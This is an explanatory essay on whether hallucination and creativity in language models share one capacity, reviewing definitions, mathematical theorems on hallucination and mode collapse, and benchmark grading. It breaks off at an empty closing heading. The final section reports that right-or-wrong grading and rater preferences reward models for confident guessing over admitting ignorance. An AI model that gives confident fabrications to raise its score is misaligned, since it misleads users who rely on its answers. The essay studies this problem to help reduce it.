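# Whether hallucination and creativity in language models are two sides of one capacity

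## The claim that hallucination and creativity are one capacity

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce text that nobody has written before. Some of this text is welcome, like a short story or an idea for an experiment, but some is false, like a reference to a book that does not exist. Researchers call such falsehoods hallucinations. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented hallucination as part of what makes these models creative. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024) cite his remark in support of the same idea in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*. The creativity researcher Oliver Bown objected in an essay for the MIT Press Reader, *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, that people can be creative without getting all their facts wrong. The dispute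 matters in practice because, if one ability produces both hallucination and creativity, engineers who stop a model from inventing facts may also stop it from inventing anything worthwhile.

A language model might invent a court case, *Marlow v. Pennick Ferries*, in which a judge in 1987 orders a ferry company to pay for luggage that a storm swept overboard. A lawyer who asked for precedents and copied this one into a brief (a written argument filed with a court) would mislead the court, but the same paragraph would give a novelist the courtroom scene they asked for.

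### How a language model writes a sentence

A language model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be picked. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the example "I went out with my friend Mr. ___". The next word will almost certainly be a surname, but nothing in the sentence determines which one, so the best guess is "Smith", the most common surname.

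The probabilities come from training. A new model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are random, so its predictions are useless. A training program feeds the model real text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well, but a high probability only means that a word is likely to come next. The resulting sentence is often true, but not always.

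The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its steps:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. A model can produce any sentence in which each word has a nonzero probability given the words before it, even if that sentence never occurred in the training text. If ten words are plausible at each of twenty positions, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences, millions of times more than any training set holds.

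Many real case names consist of a surname, "v." and a company. A model that has learned this pattern will give "Marlow" a modest probability, "v." a very high one and "Pennick" a small one, so it can produce *Marlow* through reasonable steps even though the case is fictional. The model produces a famous real case name by the same procedure, but that name occurs so often in the training text that it gets most of the probability.

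For example, Bown asked GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". The model supplied "Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?", which had the right subject and style but was not the paper's title. The last five words belong to a different paper, on alternative models of evolution.

### What the terms mean

Hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. Jiang and colleagues follow a common division between factuality hallucinations, which contradict the real world or have no basis in it, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or from the earlier text. *Marlow* is a factuality hallucination in the brief, because the brief presents it as fact. In the novel it is neither type, though it would be a faithfulness hallucination if the novelist had asked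 for a murder trial.

Confabulation is a narrower term that means filling a gap in knowledge with plausible invented detail. Psychologists use it to describe human memory, and some scientists prefer it for language models too. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues for this in the RMF24 interview *Modele AI nie halucynują. Jeśli już, to konfabulują*.

Creativity means producing content that is new and appropriate to the task. Scholars have proposed more than a hundred definitions, but Jiang and colleagues find broad agreement that a creative response is novel and useful. A response can have one of these qualities without the other, so it helps to measure them separately. Divergent creativity is how varied or unusual a model's outputs are, whether or not they succeed. Convergent creativity is how well the outputs solve the problem within its constraints. Licensed novelty is invention that the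 prompt invites and that keeps to the prompt's constraints. *Marlow* is licensed novelty in the novel but not in the brief.

Abstention means declining to answer, as when a model responds to the lawyer's request with "I don't know of a case on this point".

Calibration has two senses that people often confuse. A model has distributional calibration when the probabilities it gives to texts match how often such texts occur in the data. If "Smith" follows "Mr." one time in a hundred in the data, the model gives "Smith" a one in a hundred chance of coming next. A model has confidence calibration when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it labels "90% sure" are true. A model can have the first without the second, since it may produce case-like names at exactly the rate found in the data and still label an invented case such as *Marlow* "I am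 certain".

### Three readings of the claim

People who call hallucination and creativity one capacity may mean that the same generating process produces both (the shared-process reading). *AI Hallucinations* (Hemachandran and Rodriguez, 2025) quotes a short version of this view from Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla: "In some sense, hallucination is all LLMs [large language models] do." Bown rejects the celebration of hallucination but agrees on this point. He suggests that it might be better to call everything GPT produces a hallucination, because the model never checks its text against the world.

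In an experiment in *Shared Imagination*, one model made up questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented concept in physics, and another model answered them. The models agreed on the answers remarkably often. This suggests that models trained on similar data fabricate in similar ways rather than at random, which fits the view that invention draws on the same learned patterns as ordinary answers. It also makes the inventions look less creative, since several models may arrive at the same one.

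On the same-output reading, hallucinations and creative inventions are the same kind of text, and only the reader's purpose determines which are errors and which are inventions. This reading makes no claim about how the text arose. In a June 2026 essay written with the help of the AI assistant Copilot, Shimabukuro (2026) called the boundary between hallucination and imagination "contextual rather than structural". Chain of Thought's *Are AI hallucinations always bad?* (2026), a page from a podcast on AI, similarly describes hallucination as useful in creative work and dangerous in anything factual. O'Reilly's *AI Hallucinations*, an older version of the argument, begins with a user who asked ChatGPT to explain some software and got a good explanation that mentioned a language feature nobody had built, though it made sense and a programmer could have added it. The essay compares the feature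 with David Copperfield, who did not exist until Dickens imagined him.

In the brief, the model gave the *Marlow* paragraph as an answer to a question about the law, so it also implied that the case exists. That separates it from the paragraph in the novel, though the two may match word for word and so seem to fit this reading. Communications of the ACM's *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination* distinguishes confabulations, which fill the gaps between known things with plausible connecting stories, from fantasies, which are possibilities in an imaginary world. By that distinction, the two paragraphs differ before any reader brings a purpose to them, because one request was about the real world and the other about an imaginary one.

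The forced-trade-off reading, which is the one that matters to engineers, holds that whatever reduces hallucination must reduce creativity. *Halucinace, odvrhnutý svět civilizačního motoru*, a Czech blog post on iDNES.cz, suggests this by comparing hallucination to turbulence, which is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous but perhaps inseparable from flying. A finding that one method of reducing hallucination also makes stories duller would not establish the claim, which is that every such method has to reduce creativity.

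### The case for a link

In their survey, Jiang and colleagues liken factuality hallucinations to Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, which his contemporaries dismissed as a factual error but which later transformed the science. They liken faithfulness hallucinations to Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin, which came out of an experiment that did not go as planned. They also cite research on the brain. One study found that creative thinking engages the left prefrontal cortex, which is involved in imagination, and the right hippocampus, which is involved in memory. Other research found that jazz improvisation activates the same areas as pseudo-random movements. This evidence suggests that creative people recombine what they remember somewhat loosely, and Jiang and colleagues think language models do something similar when they hallucinate.

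The historical examples are the weakest part of this argument. People remember Copernicus's example because he was right that the Earth goes round the Sun, but no later discovery will make *Marlow* a real case. Fleming asserted nothing false. Mould got into a dish and, according to Business Standard's *The flaw in being flawless*, he investigated it instead of throwing the experiment away. Without that investigation, there would have been no penicillin. The brain studies are more relevant, but a person can recombine memories without believing the result, so the studies lend some support to a shared process and none to a forced trade-off.

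Jiang and colleagues' proposal does not require that reducing hallucination always reduces creativity. Their programme has a divergent phase, in which a model produces many unusual ideas, and a convergent phase, which establishes whether the task calls for invention, discards the harmful inventions and keeps the valuable ones. This can work only if the harmful inventions can be removed without losing the valuable ones. They also use "hallucination" for the valuable inventions, so part of the link they draw between hallucination and creativity comes from how they use the word. They acknowledge that in early 2024 research on the link was limited and benchmarks for it were lacking.

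*The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, is more guarded. It treats both creativity and hallucination as by-products of the training data, the model's design and the learned weights, which is the shared-process reading. On this account, how much hallucination is acceptable depends on the prompt. There is a source of truth for a list of the world's capitals but not for a poem. Computer code falls in between, because a programmer can write an original solution and still test whether it works.

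The column's best example is the prompt "draw like Dürer". The model has hallucinated if the picture is not in Dürer's style. Copying a Dürer from the training data avoids hallucination but creates nothing. A new picture in Dürer's style is both novel and faithful to the request. The example is hard to reconcile with a forced trade-off between creativity and avoiding hallucination, because the least creative picture and the most creative one both avoid it.

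Two further remarks in the Communications of the ACM column count against tying creativity to error. A model can hallucinate even when its tokens are sampled with almost no randomness, if it gives the wrong token the highest probability, so randomness and hallucination are separate. The column also conjectures, without offering measurements, that a model with no hallucination could still be creative, "albeit predictable", which means its output might be less surprising.

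### The reply that creativity needs evaluation

Bown's objection rests on the psychology of creativity. A creative problem has, by definition, no known solution, so solving it requires a search. The search is blind because nobody knows beforehand where the answer is, but it need not be random. A radar operator who doesn't know where an aircraft is can still sweep the whole sky in order. The search succeeds only if the answer is recognised when it turns up, so creativity requires both generating ideas and evaluating them. In brainstorming, a group does both, producing ideas first and judging them later.

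Bown distinguishes generative creativity, which produces things without a goal, from adaptive creativity, which combines production with evaluation. He counts GPT as a strong generator. It could also criticise ideas on request, but the user, whose goals the model did not share, still made the final judgement. Jiang and colleagues similarly report that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, produced surprisingly good new uses for everyday objects but failed to discard the impractical ones.

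He also describes a supermarket app that made up recipes from whatever customers had in their baskets. One of them, an "aromatic water mix", would have produced chlorine gas. This is a problem for the same-output reading, because the customers wanted novelty and got it, yet the output was still bad. The novelist would likewise reject *Marlow* if the plot needed the ferry company to win.

Bown says people can let their imagination run without mistaking it for fact. This shows that creativity and accuracy can coexist in a mind, so they are not incompatible in general, but it does not show that they coexist in a language model. When Bown wrote, he saw no checking inside the models, though he allowed that later versions might somehow solve hallucination.

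### Why a shared process does not force a trade-off

Bown's split between generation and evaluation shows how the shared-process reading can be true while the forced trade-off is false. Suppose a model proposes 100 cases for legal briefs, of which 70 are real and 30 are inventions like *Marlow*. A separate program looks each one up in a register of judgments. It catches 27 of the inventions and, because the register is incomplete, wrongly rejects 7 of the real cases. The lawyer receives 63 real cases and 3 false ones, so the share of falsehoods has dropped from 30% to about 4.5%. In general, if a share h of the proposals is invented, and the check lets through a share m of the inventions and a share k of the real cases, the share of falsehoods among what remains is

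hm / (hm + (1 − h)k)

The check affects m and k but not h, which the generator determines. The generator hasn't changed, so a novelist who uses it with the check switched off will get *Marlow* exactly as often as before. Because of the check, the lawyer never sees 7 real cases. That is a real loss of useful answers, but it doesn't affect the novelist's inventions.

A check can also operate inside the model, during generation. Training might produce a model that abstains when a lawyer asks for a precedent it lacks but still writes *Marlow* when a novelist asks for a scene. The argument gives less assurance here because the same weights do both jobs, so training that discourages invention in briefs could also discourage it in novels. This effect is not logically necessary, and experiments would be needed to establish whether it occurs.

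The trade-off between preventing hallucination and preserving creativity is more plausible where there is no record to check an output against. A checker can hardly tell whether a new scientific idea will turn out true or false, so a rule that blocks everything unverifiable will block good ideas along with bad ones. *Beyond Noise* (2026) reports an attempt to measure that loss. Language models generated 32,400 invented scientific concepts in three technical fields, and the researchers used 1,080 human judgments to help separate "Creative Synthesis" from "Groundless Fabrication". Creative Synthesis made up 4.7% of the concepts and persisted across models, fields and generation methods. In a further controlled test, models came close to scientific concepts that had appeared only after their training data ended. A blanket ban would therefore lose some good ideas, though the small share suggests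 that most of what models invent in this setting would be no loss. The researchers' ability to separate the two groups is also evidence against the view that hallucination and creativity are the same output and differ only in the reader's purpose.

### What would count as evidence

The weakest version of the claim that hallucination and creativity share a process is true by construction, because a language model writes every sentence by repeatedly sampling the next token. No experiment could refute it. A testable version says that both depend on the same components inside the model. It would gain support if disabling the components that produced the invented case *Marlow* in the legal brief also impaired the model's ability to invent it for the novel. It would lose support if the false precedent depended on a specific failure that played no part in the courtroom scene, such as a failure in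 the part of the model that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

Researchers could test the same-output reading by hiding the purpose of each output. They would take invented court cases, some written for briefs and some for novels, remove the prompts, and match the cases for length and format. The reading would be favoured if human judges, software and measurements of the model's internal activity all failed to distinguish the two groups, but success by any one of them would show that the groups differ before anyone reads them.

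The claim of a forced trade-off, that reducing hallucination must reduce creativity, is the easiest to refute because one counterexample would be enough. A method that cuts a model's false assertions and leaves its creativity intact would qualify, provided that researchers measure both in the same model, score usefulness as well as variety, and count abstentions, since a model that declines every request never hallucinates but also creates nothing. Supporting the claim would take a proof, or repeated failures across very different methods, including separate checks and retraining. The strongest evidence against it would be a method that reduced hallucination and increased creativity at once. Such a method is plausible, because a model with more accurate information about which cases exist would also be better able to detect whether one it has just invented is new.

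## What the mathematical results prove

A proof could establish the forced trade-off without experiments. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about hallucination since 2024, but each covers only a certain kind of model and depends on a particular definition of error, and creativity does not appear in most of them. Many people still take the theorems to show that hallucination is inevitable.

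### Generating valid text and recognising it

The best-known result comes from four researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues) appeared as a preprint in September 2025, and a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, was published in Nature in April 2026. The result concerns pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text and have not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. Such a model will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

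The argument connects writing valid text to recognising it. Imagine a test in which a program reads a text and must label it "valid" or "error". Half of the test texts come from the same source as the training text and are all valid. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability, and a simple rule can label a text valid if that probability is above a cutoff. A model that does badly must be giving false texts too much probability or true ones too little, and either way it will generate falsehoods. Theorem 1 makes this exact:

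err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them.
- p is the distribution that the training text comes from, which gives errors no probability, and p̂ is the model's own distribution.
- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the probability that the model gives the wrong label in the is-it-valid test, with a cutoff of 1/|E|.
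- δ is the difference between how often the model generates texts above the cutoff and how often those same texts occur under p. It is a weak measure of distributional calibration, and zero is the best value.

The proof deals separately with texts above and below the cutoff:

1. Any error above the cutoff gets the wrong label. It turns up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. Errors above the cutoff therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
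2. Any valid text at or below the cutoff also gets the wrong label. If p gives texts in this region a total probability b, these mistakes add b/2 to err_iiv, because only half of the test texts come from p.
3. By the definition of δ, the model itself puts a probability of at least b − δ in this region.
4. Valid texts can take up only a little of that probability, since there are |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E| here. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors.
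5. Adding the errors above the cutoff to those below it gives the theorem.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for questions and answers. Suppose the only question is the birthday of a person the training sample never mentions, and the source of the training text always gives the right date. There are 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A calibrated model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error, including the right one, and err_iiv is one half. With δ at zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 2/364, about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, about 99.7%.

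The bound is much weaker where the model can learn a pattern. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model rarely mistakes misspelt text for valid text, and the theorem then allows an error rate near zero. A pretrained model can write sentences nobody has written before and spell nearly every word correctly, so novelty alone does not cause errors.

The ratio of valid texts to errors, |V|/|E|, is much higher for fiction than for a factual question. A question about a birthday has very few valid answers, but when a novelist asks for a courtroom scene, almost any coherent paragraph is valid. Once valid texts outnumber errors, the right-hand side of the inequality cannot exceed zero, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate. The theorem applies to *Marlow v. Pennick Ferries* in the legal brief, but it doesn't show whether removing *Marlow* from the brief would also remove it from the novel.

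### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model has to have seen it in training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a bound that links the error rate on such arbitrary facts to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Later papers extend this bound to questions and abstentions.

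The link uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, facts that appear once in the training text indicate how many other facts never appear. With N training examples, the singleton rate sr is the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by N. If m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, then with at least 99% probability

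err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Correction terms make this minimum approximate. With 364 wrong dates, a hundred million training examples and perfect calibration, it is about 18%. The 20% is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear once divided by the total number of training examples, including repeats. If Einstein's birthday appears eight times and two strangers' birthdays appear once each, the singleton rate is 2/10.

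The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the bound by treating answers that never appeared in training as if they were chosen at random after training finished. This is valid because training cannot depend on answers it never included. The model's labels are already fixed by then, so on these questions they will be wrong half the time on average. Doubling the resulting error rate gives the probability of meeting an unseen fact, which the singleton rate estimates.

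The supplement also describes a program that comes very close to the minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen. For any other question, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at almost exactly the singleton rate. Since the program only looks up answers or guesses, the hallucinations in this theorem do not require anything like creativity.

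Facts that appear only once in the training data don't explain every hallucination either. Models often invent references, even though publications usually appear several times in training data because authors list them on web pages and other people cite them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. If the same is true of court cases, better storage could prevent some inventions like *Marlow* without affecting the model's ability to write fiction. A weak model can also fail at a task that requires no memory for facts. In an example from the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, although the word has only one. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

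### Why a model that abstains escapes the bound

Both bounds subtract δ, so they are informative only when δ is small. Ordinary pretraining keeps it small. If a model gives too little total probability to the texts above the cutoff, raising all their probabilities by the same small factor and lowering the others to compensate would improve its predictions. Training makes such adjustments until they no longer help, at which point δ is close to zero.

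If the model from the birthday example always answers "I don't know", δ rises from 0 to 1, because the source of the training text never gives that answer. The theorem's minimum falls below zero, and the model makes no errors. It has stopped imitating the training text, as any model that never errs must under the theorem. A model can lose distributional calibration in this way and still keep its confidence calibration.

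Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", another name for pretrained models. They describe a system that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything those can't answer. This system never hallucinates, so hallucination isn't inevitable for every language model. But the system also can't write a story, so it doesn't show that a creative model can avoid hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, written for a general audience, also argues that hallucination isn't inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

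A model could also avoid errors by repeating its training texts word for word, but then it would never produce anything new. In the preprint, the aim of later training is instead to stop confident falsehoods except where appropriate, as when a user asks for fiction. The authors blame the hallucinations that remain after this training partly on tests that reward guessing.

Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework does tie novelty to hallucination directly. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the framework has no separate notion of truth, and a statement counts as a fact only if the source of the training text could have produced it. If that source is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination, even a correct scientific discovery. The 2025 and 2026 papers drop this restriction, since E can be any set of errors and a new truth can belong to V.

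### New valid text without error

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked whether a program can learn to keep producing new valid text from examples alone. In their model, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all true statements of some kind. The program has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. An adversary reveals the target's strings one by one, and after each the program must output a string that has not yet appeared. The program "generates in the limit" if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs belong to the target. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) restates this definition and makes clear that the program must succeed whatever order the adversary chooses.

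Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can learn from examples to produce new valid strings for every countable list of languages, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because earlier work by Gold and Angluin showed that for most such lists, no program can work out which language the examples come from. A program can therefore learn to produce valid strings without ever learning exactly what makes a string valid.

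For example, suppose a court numbers its judgments 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, but the clerk may have skipped one number. The program isn't told whether a number was skipped, or which one. It receives the numbers of real judgments one at a time, in any order, and after each it must output the number of another real judgment. One strategy that eventually works is to output a new number larger than the count of examples so far. If the clerk skipped 7, the program can output 7 only in the first six steps. After that, every number it outputs is new and belongs to a real judgment, although it can never determine whether the clerk skipped one.

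This theorem would refute the forced trade-off if creativity meant only producing new and valid outputs, because the program eventually stops making errors but keeps producing new outputs. However, the theorem does not measure usefulness or surprise, and a large judgment number is new and correct without being interesting. There is also no general limit on how long the errors may last. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) reports a stronger guarantee from the same work for finite lists, where the errors end after a number of distinct examples that depends only on the list.

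### The cost in breadth

The drawback of the safe strategy is that after a thousand examples the program never again names a judgment numbered 1,000 or below, even if hundreds of them are real and unseen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed a similar effect in their algorithm, which at first covers a wide range of strings with some errors and later narrows its range to avoid them. Machine-learning researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. It was an open question whether it could be avoided until *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that in most cases it cannot.

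A training method is consistent if, as the training sample grows, the probability that the resulting program can output any invalid string, or any string already in the sample, tends to zero. It has breadth if the probability that the program can output every unseen valid string tends to one. For most collections of candidate languages, no training method achieves both consistency and breadth with a large class of models, including those that predict the next token.

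To see why, suppose the court's program must eventually be able to name every real judgment it has not seen, and no others. An adversary holds back number 7 and starts revealing the rest. The clerk may have skipped 7, and in that case the program would fail unless it eventually ruled 7 out. Once it does, the adversary reveals 7 and holds back another number until the program rules that one out, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the clerk skipped none, yet the program keeps wrongly ruling out real judgments.

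This theorem is the strongest mathematical support for a trade-off. Breadth resembles divergent creativity, since a program with a narrower range produces less varied output. But the program here loses real judgments it could have named, not invented ones like *Marlow*, so the theorem does not show that a model that stops inventing precedents must also write less imaginative novels.

The requirements are also very strict. A model fails the consistency requirement if it can produce even one falsehood in a billion outputs, and it fails the breadth requirement if it misses a single valid string. A model could still cover nearly the full range with very few errors, which would satisfy most users.

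The impossibility also depends on the program seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that consistency and breadth are compatible for every countable collection once the program also sees examples labelled as invalid. In the court example, the program could safely keep every unseen number in play until someone told it that there is no judgment 7. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining could do the same for language models. This is a serious problem for the claim that the trade-off is forced, because in this setting one method removes the errors and keeps the whole range of valid output.

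### What partial breadth changes

Later researchers have relaxed the demand for complete breadth. According to *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), Charikar and Pabbaraju studied a version called exhaustive generation and constructed a collection of languages for which no algorithm can achieve it. Kleinberg and Wei allowed a program to miss infinitely many valid strings and measured the density of its output instead, so a program that eventually produces every second valid string has a density of one half.

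With a measure of partial breadth, we can ask how much breadth a program gains by making more errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies programs that may keep hallucinating at a fixed rate forever. For one collection of languages, a program can generate without any errors, and allowing any amount of hallucination does not increase its breadth.

A more general theorem in the same paper shows that for any hallucination rate β above zero and any density α up to one half, there is a collection where a program that hallucinates at rate β can reach density α. At a lower rate, the program cannot generate successfully at all, even if it gives up on breadth. Some hallucination is therefore unavoidable for these collections, but raising the rate above β adds no variety, because the program still cannot exceed density α.

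The collections in this theorem are unusual in that none of them can be countable. If one were, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm would eventually generate from it without errors. These collections show that no single trade-off between accuracy and breadth holds for every collection. The theorem does not address whether real language behaves like any of the collections it uses.

### Karpowicz's impossibility theorem

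Two papers from 2025 connect hallucination and creativity more directly. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model's answer as the outcome of an auction in which internal components, each with partial knowledge, compete for influence. An ideal answer would have four properties:

- The components report their knowledge truthfully.
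- The answer carries no more confidence than the components supplied, a requirement called semantic information conservation.
- Every relevant component takes part.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the components can guarantee all four when they compete over a relevant fact that they all hold. The proof uses the Green–Laffont theorem from mechanism design, the study of how rules shape the behaviour of self-interested participants. The theorem shows that a rule that makes participants truthful and produces an efficient result cannot in general also balance its budget. The conflict disappears when the components do not compete.

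Karpowicz derives the conflict among the four properties, but connects it to hallucination by defining hallucination as excess confidence, and says that the theorem does not prove that the answer is false. If two components of a model put the probability of a trade agreement at 70% and 60%, and the model combines them by adding their log-odds, its answer has a probability of about 78%, higher than either component gave. That could be overconfidence. But if the components had independent evidence, and agreement and no agreement started out equally likely, 78% would be exactly right.

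Karpowicz's example raises a similar doubt. A user asks how negotiations between two countries ended, and the model has information that they discussed trade but none about the result. It could invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%, or answer that the countries were discussing trade but that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz counts the second answer as a sacrifice because users may find it irritating and unsatisfying. That is a drawback for a company that wants satisfied users, but the answer is truthful and uses all the information the model has.

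Conservation conflicts with creativity by definition. A new analogy contains something the components did not supply, so it breaks the rule whether or not it misleads anyone. Karpowicz also proves that meaningful reasoning breaks strict conservation, and concludes that enforcing conservation is the wrong way to make models safe. If sound reasoning and good analogies both break the rule, breaking it cannot be what makes an output a hallucination. Karpowicz treats creativity as deliberately widening what the model may say, and does not claim that all creativity is factual error.

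### The trade-off with a parameter α

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that mechanisms for creative generation "necessarily increase hallucination risk". They also prove by diagonalisation that hallucination is inevitable. They list all possible models and all possible inputs, then define the correct answers so that the first differs from the first model's answer to the first input, the second differs from the second model's answer to the second input, and so on. Every model therefore gives at least one wrong answer.

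Under this definition, "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination whenever the defined truth is something else. Another of their theorems concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this in every case. The theorem requires the model to answer yes or no, so the model again cannot abstain. Neither result conflicts with the finding that a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining.

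Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but their written proof guarantees only one failure per model. It matches input number k with model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k. Matching each model with infinitely many inputs would repair the proof. Even then, the failures could make up a tiny share of what people ask. Karpowicz cites work by Suzuki and colleagues showing that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible.

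Creativity does not appear in any of these theorems. Mohsin and colleagues claim in their overview that creative mechanisms necessarily raise the risk of hallucination, but they cite earlier papers and give no proof. They also describe a pattern in which low temperature produces accurate but repetitive text and high temperature produces more variety and more errors, but this pattern concerns only the temperature setting.

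The paper also weights accuracy against creativity by a parameter α, but a weighting like this cannot by itself establish that the two conflict. In its simplest form, the weighted score is αA + (1 − α)C, where A is a model's score for accuracy and C its score for creativity. A cautious model with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 beats an inventive one with scores of 0.6 and 0.8 when α is above one half, and loses when α is below it. But a model that scored 0.9 for accuracy and 0.8 for creativity would do at least as well as both at every value of α. The formula does not rule out such a model, so anyone who uses it to argue for a forced trade-off has to assume the conflict or find evidence for it elsewhere.

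## How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Under the theorems about pretraining, a model can still avoid errors by abstaining. Yet chatbots continue to invent birthdays and court cases after further training. Kalai and colleagues blame much of this on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so a model that guesses when uncertain will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. If this explanation is right, some hallucination results from how models are graded, and developers could reduce it by changing what they reward.

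### When a guess pays

Suppose a lawyer asks a model which court decided a certain case, and the model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Under binary grading, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better on average whenever the answer has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues state formally that if test-takers know the grading is binary, abstaining is never their best response, whatever they believe about the correct answer. This also applies to models that search the web, because they face the same choice when a search doesn't settle the question.

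The gain from one guess can be tiny, but it adds up over a long test. A model that guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. Binary grading doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the model scores about 10 points higher than one that abstained every time.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If each wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering becomes

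p − (1 − p)L

This equals p(1 + L) − L, so it is above zero only when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so a test designer who wants models to answer only when they are more than 90% sure should set a penalty of 9.

If the model is 60% sure of the court and the penalty is 3, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Abstaining scores 0, so the model should abstain. Under binary grading the same answer has an expected score of 0.6, and the model should give it.

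| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | abstain |

The model knows exactly as much in the last row as in the first. Only the scoring differs.

### How popular benchmarks score "I don't know"

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report results. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields; and SWE-bench, in which a model's software repair either passes a set of tests or fails.

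WildBench is the exception to right-or-wrong grading, since a language model rates each response from 1 to 10. But its rating guide suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Language models also do some of the grading on three of the other nine benchmarks, so a convincing wrong answer may occasionally earn a point.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that adding a few hallucination tests would not change the incentive to guess much. A model that did well on those tests by abstaining would lose points on nearly all the others. In OpenAI's account for general readers, Kalai and colleagues contrast one good hallucination test with "hundreds of traditional accuracy-based evals".

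Benchmarks affect a model's weights indirectly, because developers want high scores and choose training methods that produce them. Some training also uses binary grading directly. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, describe a common method in which a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a wrong guess again scores no worse than abstaining. They report that models become worse at abstaining after this training, even when they express uncertainty in their written reasoning.

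Human preferences can also encourage guessing. Mohsin and colleagues point out that people who rate answers for training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A reward model trained on their ratings can then give a plausible invention a higher score than an admission of ignorance. Changing the scoring of every benchmark would not remove this pressure.

### Stating the rule in the question

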